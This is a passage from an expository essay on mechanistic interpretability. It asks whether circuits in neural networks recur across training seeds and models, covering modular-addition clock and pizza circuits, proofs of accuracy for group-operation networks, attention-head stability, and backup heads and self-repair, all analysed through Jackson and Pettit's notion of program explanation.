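where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs for all pairs (a, b) form a flat disc, as the averages do in a pizza circuit. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a *torus*, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions.

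The team trained at least 703 networks of four designs. Equal shifts were typical in three of the designs, including those supposed to produce clocks and pizzas. Only networks that received a and b side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention, formed a torus. The team also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation at the frequency the team examined in each network, so even the clock contained a disc.

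This evidence comes from the first layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found a difference in the final scores. On their scale, where 1 means that the score of the right answer doesn't depend on a − b, their clock network got 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. Two networks could form the same disc and still use it differently. But the newer paper also found that neurons in supposed clocks were most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of a pizza network.

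### When a more abstract description helps

Researchers in this dispute who find different circuits repeatedly respond by describing what the circuits share in more abstract terms. This can be right, since a program explanation is supposed to leave out details that don't matter. For example, "uses some suitable frequency" is true of many more networks than "uses frequency 17", and it ensures the right answer just as well.

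To check a broader description, we can apply Jackson and Pettit's invariance test to every circuit it covers, including ones that no network has learned. Clocks and pizzas have a shared description that passes. Both give scores of the form

score(c) = g(a, b) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

In the clock g is always 1, and in the pizza it is |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|. Because g doesn't depend on c, it can change which answer scores highest only if it is 0 or negative. The description "gives scores of this form, with a suitable frequency and a positive g" is therefore enough to explain why a network gets the right answer. We can also expect trouble when g is close to 0. But the description doesn't specify how far the right answer scores above the others, so it can't explain why one network is less reliable than another on nearly opposite pairs. To explain where the scores come from, we still need the circles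 and what the later weights do with them.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests a broader description: networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. For addition, the shape is the torus, and the disc is one of its projections. This description is too broad to specify a program that adds correctly, so it might hold for every network without explaining why any of them gets the right answer. A projection that keeps only the circle for a loses all information about b, so no later layer could add the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, even the disc for frequency 1 puts 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 at the same central point, although their answers are 8 and 10.

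Part of the proposal about approximate cosets has a similar weakness. McCracken and colleagues say that neurons after the first layer are active on *linear combinations* of approximate cosets. But by their definition, {0, 1, 2, 3} and {0, 1, 2} are both approximate cosets modulo 5, and subtracting the second from the first leaves only 3. We can isolate any number this way, so linear combinations of approximate cosets can produce any pattern of activity, and this part of the proposal excludes nothing. The proposal also claims that first-layer neurons follow cosine curves with a small number of frequencies. This claim could have been false, because a network could calculate 2 + 4 modulo 5 without using a circle, by adding them as ordinary numbers and subtracting 5 because 6 is more than 4.

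A description can also be empty because it mentions the effect it is meant to explain. If clocks, pizzas, coset circuits and the networks with twisted curves turned out to have nothing in common except that they "compute the group operation", every network with this property would give the right answers, but we would learn no more from that than from being told that a glass broke because it was fragile. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use approximate cosets for all groups, though they have tested only cyclic groups and rely on Stander and colleagues for shuffles. If they can define an approximate coset for the other groups only by looking at what successful networks use, the conjecture won't explain why those networks succeed.

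### Proofs of accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, responded to the disagreement over S₅ by describing the circuits in more detail. The standard representation acts on five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each card, and the matrix for a shuffle simply rearranges them. In the circuits that Wu and colleagues found, there is a neuron for each ordered pair of these points, making 25 in all. Together they give the answer c the score

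score(c) = − the sum over all pairs (p, q) of (p · Mq) × ReLU(v · (p − q))

Here M is the matrix for a⁻¹cb⁻¹, v is a fixed list of four numbers, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If c is the right answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the identity, so Mq is q. The formula then subtracts p · q, multiplied by the ReLU term, for each pair. The product p · q is largest when p and q are the same point, but then p − q is 0 and so is the ReLU term. The largest products therefore contribute nothing, and the formula subtracts less for the right answer than for any other.

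This account shows how the two earlier ones fit together. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's input from one of the shuffles fits both the matrix description and the coset description, it comes from a set of points of this kind. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits them with unifying the two. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled to find that networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the other representation needs at least ten points, so a complete circuit takes 100 neurons instead of 25. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies which representations networks select for finite groups in general, and how they organise the matrices within a representation.

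Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to turn each one into a proof that a network is accurate. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles and check the answers. A proof that uses an explanation should be shorter. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong answer's. It then uses the real network's weights to calculate how much its scores could differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the right answer scores 10 in the idealised network and the best wrong answer scores 4. If the right answer's score can be at most 2 lower in the real network, and a wrong answer's at most 3 higher, then the right answer scores at least 8 and every wrong answer at most 7, so the real network is still correct.

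The formula depends on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the lead in the idealised network is the same for every pair of shuffles, and the program can check that network on a single pair. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

A proof that uses the explanation is a guarantee in Jackson and Pettit's sense. It relies only on how close the network is to the idealised one, so it would apply equally to any other network that is as close. Checking all 14,400 pairs shows only that this particular network answers correctly. Being close enough to a complete circuit of this kind programs for the right answer with certainty, as being in the warm cluster did for the output "warm" in the invented colour network.

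Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, with an average accuracy of 100%. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation, either because v differed between neurons or because some pairs of points had no neuron. These networks answer correctly without a complete circuit of this kind, so a network doesn't need one to be accurate, and having one doesn't make a difference, in Pettit's sense, to whether a network of this design learns the task.

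The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. It requires two contributions to cancel when the combined shuffle is in a certain coset, but leaves open how large their total is otherwise. If the total were close to 0 for many other shuffles, the network would make mistakes. The lack of a guarantee doesn't refute the explanation, because the program uses the worst case for everything an explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues admit it may be more pessimistic than necessary. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation was false, the results again appeared to support it, so passing those tests was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

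Both earlier descriptions of individual neurons fit all 100 networks, but nobody has derived a guarantee of the right answer from them, because they leave out how the neurons work together. The description that yields a guarantee covers only about half of the networks. A single account might still cover the rest. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum over pairs, much as a sample is used to estimate an average. If so, a proof would need to bound the error of that approximation.

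## Attention heads that change place between seeds

Few language models allow the kind of proof that Wu and colleagues gave for networks trained on S₅. Researchers usually have to compare the parts of two models to find out whether their training runs produced the same mechanism. An attention head from one run may be in a different layer in the other, or have no clear counterpart there. A program explanation can still hold if a head changes layers, but a missing counterpart is a more serious problem because the explanation requires some part of each model to perform the same function.

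### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

"Lamb" means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word like "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. They used Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training and extra runs from other seeds. They also measured how well each model distinguished meanings by checking whether its internal representations of "lamb" differed most between sentences where people judged the meanings least related.

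Nine runs of the smallest model (14 million parameters) differed only in their seeds. Their scores rose sharply at about the same time, and attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But the head that attended most strongly to this word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a similar pattern in previous-token heads, which tended to form after about 1,000 steps whatever the seed, but in different places.

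We should expect this if the property of containing a head that attends to the clarifying word programs for the ability. Whether the head is in layer 3 or layer 4 is a detail of the realizer, like the position of the molecule that cracked the flask. The shared timing adds little because it is only an earlier cause, like the training recipe.

It is less certain that the heads in different runs do the same job. In the test sentences, the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would attend to it as well as a head that picks out clarifying words. In the main release of the model, Rivière and Trott distinguished the two using phrases like "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two leading heads still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". For the nine other runs, they tracked attention only in the original sentences.

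Heads were disabled only in the main releases, so for the other runs we know where a head attends but not whether the model relies on it. In the small model, disabling the two leading heads lowered the score by about 21 percentage points more, on average over training, than disabling two other heads in the same layer. This is good evidence that the two leading heads mattered in that model, though the intact model was poor at the task.

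### Matching heads across 1,210 training runs

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares heads on a much larger scale. The researchers used two training procedures on each of 13 model designs, which gave 26 kinds of model. They trained the 24 kinds with two, four or eight layers 50 times each, and the two kinds with GPT-2 Small's 12-layer design five times each. Runs of the same kind differed only in their seed.

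To match heads, they gave the models 100 short texts, including pieces of stories, recipes and computer code. For each head and text, they recorded how much attention every token gave to itself and to each earlier token. They then compared the records of two heads by *cosine similarity*. If one record is the list x₁, x₂, … and the other is y₁, y₂, …, this is

similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) × √(y₁² + y₂² + …))

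The researchers scored the similarity of two attention heads from 0, if they never attend to the same place, to 1, if their attention is identical. For each head in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run, and called the average of these best scores the head's *stability*. A head's number within its layer doesn't affect its stability.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was usually near the middle in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When the researchers let a head match heads in any layer, many middle-layer heads matched best with one in a neighbouring layer. The scores rose only slightly, though, so movement between layers can't account for most of the lower stability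 of the middle layers.

An average of 0.70 can arise in very different ways. The best head in each of the 49 other runs might score 0.70, or 28 of those runs might contain a perfect match while the best head in each of the remaining 21 scores only 0.3. In the second case, a claim that runs of this kind have such a head would be true of just over half of them. A program explanation of one run depends on whether that run has the head, so the spread of the scores matters more than their average.

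The training procedure also affected stability. Half of the kinds of model were trained with Adam, a common procedure, and half with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers, and it barely changed the quality of predictions. The researchers tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 kinds with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (Two-layer models provide only two points, so their correlation was always 1 or −1.) So the claim "models like this learn such a head" may be true for one training procedure but not for another whose models predict about equally well.

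### What a similarity score is worth

Even heads that do quite different things can have fairly similar attention. Take one head that always attends to the preceding token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. At the first token, both have nowhere else to attend, so they agree completely. On a text of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

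The study found that the stability of attention heads across seeds fell from 0.68 on texts of five tokens to 0.30 on texts of 50. The researchers attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens in longer texts. Part of the fall may occur because unrelated heads look more alike on short texts.

Taking the best match raises the scores further, most in layers whose heads resemble one another. The researchers found in a separate measurement that heads in early and late layers were much more alike than those in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer attended in nearly the same way, each would match all eight heads in the same layer of another run. A stability of 1.0 would then show that the *layer* is reproducible without showing that any particular head is. To correct for this, we could measure how much better a head matches its best counterpart in another run than it matches the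 most similar other head in its own model.

The score also measures only where a head attends. Two heads may attend to the same words but add different information to the prediction. For example, some induction heads attended to the right token but made it less likely.

To test whether unstable heads matter, the researchers removed heads one at a time from one run of each kind and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to hurt predictions more than removing others in the same layer. But the researchers call the correlations small and somewhat noisy, and each is based on only the 8, 12 or 16 heads in a layer. The results are a reason not to dismiss unstable heads as unimportant, but they don't establish that the most important heads are the least reproducible.

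The *residual stream*, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds, was more stable than the heads that feed it. This may explain how runs with different heads can still make similar predictions. However, the researchers used a different measure for the residual stream, so a 0.9 there and a 0.7 for attention are not on the same scale. Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the residual stream measure depends on which inputs a model treats as similar, so it ignores any rotation of the model's internal coordinates.

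### When no head matches

Suppose that model A has an induction head in layer five and that no head in any layer of model B scores above 0.4 against it. There are several ways this could happen:

- B has an induction head whose attention differs from A's on ordinary texts, where there is often nothing to copy.
- Several heads in B share the work that one head does in A.
- B completes repeated names by another method.
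- B cannot complete repeated names.

In the first two cases, B still contains some circuit that does an induction head's job, but in the other two it doesn't, at least among its attention heads. Since the similarity score could be 0.4 in all four cases, a failed match neither refutes nor supports the program explanation of B's behaviour.

We can explain the cracked flask without finding the molecule responsible, because physics gives us reason to think there was one. B's correct answers don't give us similar reason to think it has an induction head. If a search of B finds no matching part, nobody has yet shown that it has a realizer.

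It is better to search B for a part that does the job than for one that resembles A's. A search for resemblance can miss heads that do the same job differently, and it can pick out heads with similar attention that serve different purposes. The test for induction heads on repeated random tokens can find an induction head in B without any reference to A, and removing that head can then show whether B uses it.

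### Whether the predictions agree

Different seeds may also lead models to behave differently, in which case we shouldn't expect one explanation to cover them all. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities p and q that two models give to each possible next token:

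divergence = the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly. If one gives "Quimby" a probability of 0.91, the other gives it 0.94, and both give the rest to the same alternative, the divergence is about 0.007. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 instead, it is about 0.37.

For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. They then converged until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context and diverged, even though each kept getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

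The last phase began around the time induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training, though the timing alone can't show that. Models from different seeds agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on nouns and verbs, and on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they started.

Universality therefore has most to explain where models reliably do the same thing. Completing "Aldous Quimby" may be such a case. The name is rare, but its earlier mention makes the next word easy to predict, and the models agreed strongly on tokens they found very predictable. If two models give quite different probabilities to the next noun in a story, the difference between their heads might be part of the reason. We would then want an explanation of each model that shows this difference.

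### What gets a circuit, and where

Two models might have dedicated components for the same things but organise those components differently. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) looks for this in two language models for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using 58 elements of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust.

In Python, `for` starts a loop. Wilam collected the neurons that were active in every prompt of a varied set containing `for` loops, then discarded those that were also active when the word "for" appeared only in places such as comments or variable names. If 1,000 neurons responded to every loop and 900 of them also responded to the bare word, 100 of the 1,000 would remain, giving the loop a *concept fraction* of 0.1.

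The two models ranked the elements similarly by this fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the fraction peaked in very different layers, around 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The number of active neurons also grew differently; for six simple Python keywords, it jumped in Qwen's second and third layers, while in DeepSeek it stayed near zero until about layer 10 and then climbed steadily. Wilam concludes that the models agree on which elements get a circuit, but that the circuit's location and the way it builds up across layers differ between models.

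The distinction suits program explanation, in which we can cite what the models share and leave the layer to the process explanation. However, the models share quite little. A ranking shows which elements have relatively many dedicated neurons, and two models could agree on it while using those neurons for different computations. Wilam also thinks that the fraction depends largely on how ambiguous a keyword is. "For" is a common English word, so it often appears outside loops, whichever model reads the code. The agreement may therefore reflect features of Python and Rust more than any mechanism common to Qwen and DeepSeek.

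Wilam's test of whether the neurons matter covered only Python in Qwen. Removing an element's dedicated neurons had the expected selective effect for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, and the effect was clearly larger than that of removing random neurons. The effect was marginal for `for` and function definitions, and `break` failed the test. Nobody has shown that the corresponding neurons in DeepSeek do anything. The study compared only two models, which differ in their design and training data as well as their starting weights, so it can't show how much of the difference in *where* and *how* would appear between two seeds of one model.

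### Features that match after a rotation

We may fail to match two models because they use different internal coordinates, much as two maps of a town look different if only one has north at the top. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests this idea on a small transformer that tracks nested brackets and on nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, small extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers often treat each direction as a feature.

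An autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed failed on the activations of another. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. The paper then fits a single rotation to bring the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's, and applies the same autoencoder again. In the table, an explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The ranges cover different places in the model.

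| Test on the Pythia seeds | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

How impressive this match is depends on how easily a rotation could match two models that share nothing. If we allowed any transformation, a long enough look-up table could turn A's activations into B's, and a match would be worthless as evidence. A rotation is much less flexible because it can't move unrelated points onto one another one by one. In 512 dimensions, it has 130,816 adjustable numbers with which to fit about 34 million activation values from 256 texts of 256 tokens each.

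Good reconstruction doesn't require the points to match one by one. In the bracket model, the autoencoder scored 0.98 to 0.99 on rotated activations from other seeds, and 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as the original activations. The noise scored almost as well even though it carries no information about the brackets, so a good reconstruction mainly shows that two sets of activations have the same overall shape.

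The fitted rotations also look just like random ones, which the paper presents as a central finding. This supports the idea that each model's coordinates are arbitrary, but a rotation fitted between models with nothing in common would probably look random too.

A third result is hard to reconcile with the proposal. Before any rotation, the autoencoders' directions matched across the Pythia seeds, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If a random rotation separated the features of two models, the best match for a given direction among about 4,000 others should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, in which case the match would come from the autoencoders and not from the models.

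The correlations in the table are better evidence, because noise is unlikely to activate a feature at the right tokens. They suggest that the seeds share a good deal, but in most places in the model, fewer than half of the features correspond well even after rotation. The causal evidence is weaker still. In the bracket model, the effects of removing components from one seed were used to predict the effects in four others. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, against a target of 0.99 set in advance, although the models behaved almost identically.

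A fair control would fit the same kind of rotation between a trained model and one that should lack its features, such as a model of the same design trained on text with shuffled words. Researchers would fit this rotation and the one between ordinary seeds on one set of texts, then test both on another. If the ordinary seeds matched much better than the control, that would be evidence that they share features. To test whether a matched feature also plays the same role in both models, researchers could remove it from each and compare what changes. Without such a test, "has these features up to a rotation" describes the models' internal geometry but doesn't identify a realizer that produces the behaviour.

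### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) includes a control of this kind in its method. Sun and Toneva define an *interpretation* as a description of the algorithm that a model uses, and an *implementation* as any model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, two higher-order properties count as the same if they have the same possible realizers.

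Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing components that don't belong to its circuit for the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. They don't take a good fit at face value but ask whether a model is closer to its own variants than to the other model. Let p₁ be the proportion of trials in which the first model is at least as close to its own variant, and p₂ the same proportion for the second. The score, *congruity*, is

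congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two models use the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart, so each proportion should be about one half and congruity about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, both proportions are 1 and congruity is 0. The formula can mislead when the proportions differ. If the first model's variants lie close together in the middle of the second's widely scattered variants, p₁ could be 1 and p₂ could be 0, and congruity would be 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart.

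Sun and Toneva checked the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, even when their designs differed. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The measure therefore detects degrees of similarity, and in this case performing the same task was not enough for two models to score high.

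They then tested sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families' activations could also differ because of differences in training data and design. A cleaner comparison would use two seeds of one model that need different numbers of heads for this task, like those He and colleagues found.

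The method can't support a program explanation when the search for a matching part has failed. In the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know the circuit already so that they could leave it alone and change everything else. Their variants therefore keep the realizer fixed, whereas Jackson and Pettit's test alters it. If nobody can find the components that do the job in some run, nobody can make the variants.

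## Models in which no single component is necessary

The spare head that could have completed "Quimby" may be in model A itself, rather than in a model from another training run. If researchers remove the head that actually completed it, A may still write "Quimby", and they could wrongly conclude that the removed head never mattered.

A model in which no single component is necessary also suits Jackson and Pettit's invariance test, because when a spare head takes over inside A, the realizer changes while the weights of the rest of the network stay the same.

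### Two heads and a push of 2

Suppose that A writes "Quimby" whenever its heads raise the word's logit by at least 2, and that two of its heads can each raise it by up to 3. The heads might work in three ways:

- Both push at full strength on every page where a name repeats.
- The first head pushes, and the second starts only when the first is missing.
- The heads form one distributed mechanism. Each pushes by 1.5 on this page, and neither adjusts if the other disappears.

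The total push in each case is as follows:

| Arrangement | Intact model | Without the first head | Without the second head | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One pushes, one is a backup | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Distributed | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the first two arrangements, the model still writes "Quimby" after losing one head and stops only when it loses both. Someone who removed the heads one at a time and looked only at the word would conclude that neither mattered. The logit is more informative, because it falls by 3 if both heads were raising it and doesn't fall if one was a backup. In the distributed arrangement, losing either head stops the model from writing the word.

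Comparing the loss from removing both heads with the losses from removing each one alone also helps. When both heads push, removing either one causes a loss of 3 and removing both causes a loss of 6. For the distributed heads, the losses are 1.5 each and 3 together. With a backup, removing either head alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 3. A joint loss greater than the sum of the separate losses therefore suggests a backup, although a later layer that stops responding once the push is large enough could produce the same pattern.

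A distributed mechanism with more heads can still work after losing any one of them. If ten heads contributed 0.3 each, none could produce the behaviour alone. Removing one would leave a total of 2.7 and removing three would leave 2.1, so the model would fail only after losing a fourth.

The efficacious heads are the ones that raised the word's logit on the actual run. Both heads did so in the first arrangement, but only the first head did in the second. In the third, both were efficacious together, like two people pushing a car that neither could move alone. Researchers can't identify the efficacious heads by ablation alone, because ablating a head creates a different run. They also need to measure how much each head adds to the word's logit while the model is intact.

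### The part that does the work

Philosophers call the first arrangement *overdetermination*, in which several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. They call the second *pre-emption*, in which one cause acts and a backup would have acted if the first had not. Jackson and Pettit exclude both cases from their account of which properties are efficacious, so applying the account here means extending it.

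Pettit remarks that the item that produces the effect may be only part of the realizer, which helps with the extension. The motion of all the water's molecules realizes its temperature, but only one of them cracks the flask. Similarly, in a model with a backup, both heads and whatever keeps the second one idle realize the property of having a reliable way to find a repeated name and copy what followed, but only the first head acts on this page. The second is like a molecule that would have hit the glass if the other had missed. It belongs in the program explanation, which covers what would have happened otherwise, but not in the process explanation of this "Quimby".

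Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses both pre-emption and simultaneous overdetermination in neural networks. In an example of simultaneous overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test based only on what would have happened without each rock implies that neither broke it. Mueller counts the backup heads in language models as pre-emption. He wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because components that favour the same answer usually add to one another's effect, so removing one leaves a measurable change.

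Dutta and colleagues published a possible case the same year. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time while the model reasons step by step. But this doesn't show that each pathway would have been enough alone.

Mueller also says that simple ablations would find the first head in a case of pre-emption and miss only the backup. As the table shows, this is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, ablating either head alone leaves the output unchanged, so a test that looks only at the output misses both. He proposes injecting activity into a component as well as removing it, to see whether the behaviour appears where it normally wouldn't. Either head in the pre-emption case could then produce "Quimby" with a push of 3, whereas a distributed head injected at its usual 1.5 could not.

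### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. They found three *name-mover* heads that help to write "Mary", and eight backup heads that compensated when those three were removed. McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B, another language model, and named it the *Hydra effect*. The general term is now *self-repair*.

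*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for self-repair in ordinary text, mainly by removing individual attention heads from Pythia-1B over a million tokens and focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head normally contributed most. For many later heads, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss, and the same was true in other model sizes and families. Removing a head still usually left a small but noticeable change in the logit.

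*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the margin by which GPT-2 Small's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John". Removing the three main name-movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

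The real heads therefore fall between the first two arrangements. They already pushed the output towards "Mary" before the removal, so they helped cause the original answer. They pushed harder afterwards, which explains why the joint loss exceeded the sum of the individual losses.

To check that this response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads therefore lowers the margin by about 0.85 when the backups can't respond, three times the 0.28 drop when they can.

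Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly idle backup head can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant one while the main heads are present. They therefore looked for heads whose removal did more damage once the main heads were gone. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name-movers, the success rate fell to 40%, which is no better than guessing. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name-movers and not to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing part had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

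The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms and models. The method's scores correlated positively with the amount of repair each head performed in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method to add induction heads to incomplete circuits in eight other models. These heads helped more than random ones in all eight models, but more than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

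### Pushing harder or holding back less

A model can also seem to repair itself without any component taking over. Suppose that A's two heads each push by 3, and that another head cancels one third of their combined push. The intact model has a total of 6 − 2 = 4. Without the first head, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, which is still just enough. Removing a push of 3 lowers the total by only 2 because the cancelling head has less to cancel.

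In GPT-2 Small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to two heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the name-mover heads are removed, these two heads attend less to the name and so lower its logit less. The backup heads instead attend more to the name and raise its logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They think components that appear to switch on after an ablation are responding to the strength of an earlier signal in the same way they always do.

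Ablation can't easily test this, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal in steps. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed those neurons from their normal value, which they call a dose of λ = 1, through a neutral value at λ = 0, to the value for the opposite verdict at λ = −1. At each dose, they measured how much later parts of the model supported the original verdict. If such a part responds in proportion, its contribution is

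contribution = b + γλ

where b and γ are fixed numbers. For example, if b is 1 and γ is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at the neutral dose and 3 when the signal reverses. It goes from opposing the verdict to supporting it, but it follows the same rule throughout. A component that switched on would instead stay level until the signal fell far enough, and only then begin to rise.

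Of the 81 parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these had a negative γ. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the range. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Mary and John sentences, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same rule, all with a negative γ.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these parts. It is weaker evidence that the backups had been suppressing "Mary". A head with b = 1 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 1 at the neutral dose, so it supports the answer from the start. The figures from Gong and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 backups as a group behave this way, though the two papers measure contributions differently. Ahmad and colleagues also caution that their main experiments covered one task at one position in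 the text. They tested parts whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may not be typical.

The distinction affects what counts as another realizer. A backup that copies the name more strongly can realize the same property as the missing head, but a suppressor that weakens can't, because it never copied anything. If A still writes "Quimby" after an ablation, the remaining push toward that name may have been large enough without a second copying mechanism taking over.

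### One model, many circuits

Redundancy also makes it hard to say which circuit a model has. Automated searches usually start with the whole network and discard connections one at a time, as long as the output barely changes. Suppose such a search checks only whether A writes "Quimby", and both heads push by 3. If the search starts by removing the first head, A still writes "Quimby", so the search discards that head and has to keep the second. In the opposite order, it keeps the first. The two searches return entirely different circuits for the same model on the same page, and each leaves out a head that was efficacious.

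If the second head is a backup, a search that discards the first head will return only the backup, even though it did nothing on the actual run.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied this kind of variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each text had five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to give the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture weighted by frequency. For each model, the researchers searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions, with newly drawn texts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

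Circuits from different conditions contained somewhat different connections, but this is weak evidence that the models copied rare and common words by separate routes. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87–93% turned up in just one of its three searches. The connections unique to a condition also weren't specialised for it, since adding them to the connections common to all five conditions improved accuracy in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own.

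The *universal core* is the set of connections common to all five conditions. With only the core, the final probability of the correct word was 0.72 to 1.07 times what it was with the full circuit. Under a stricter measurement, which kept only the core's own connections intact, the core retained between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Also keeping every other connection leading out of the core's components raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

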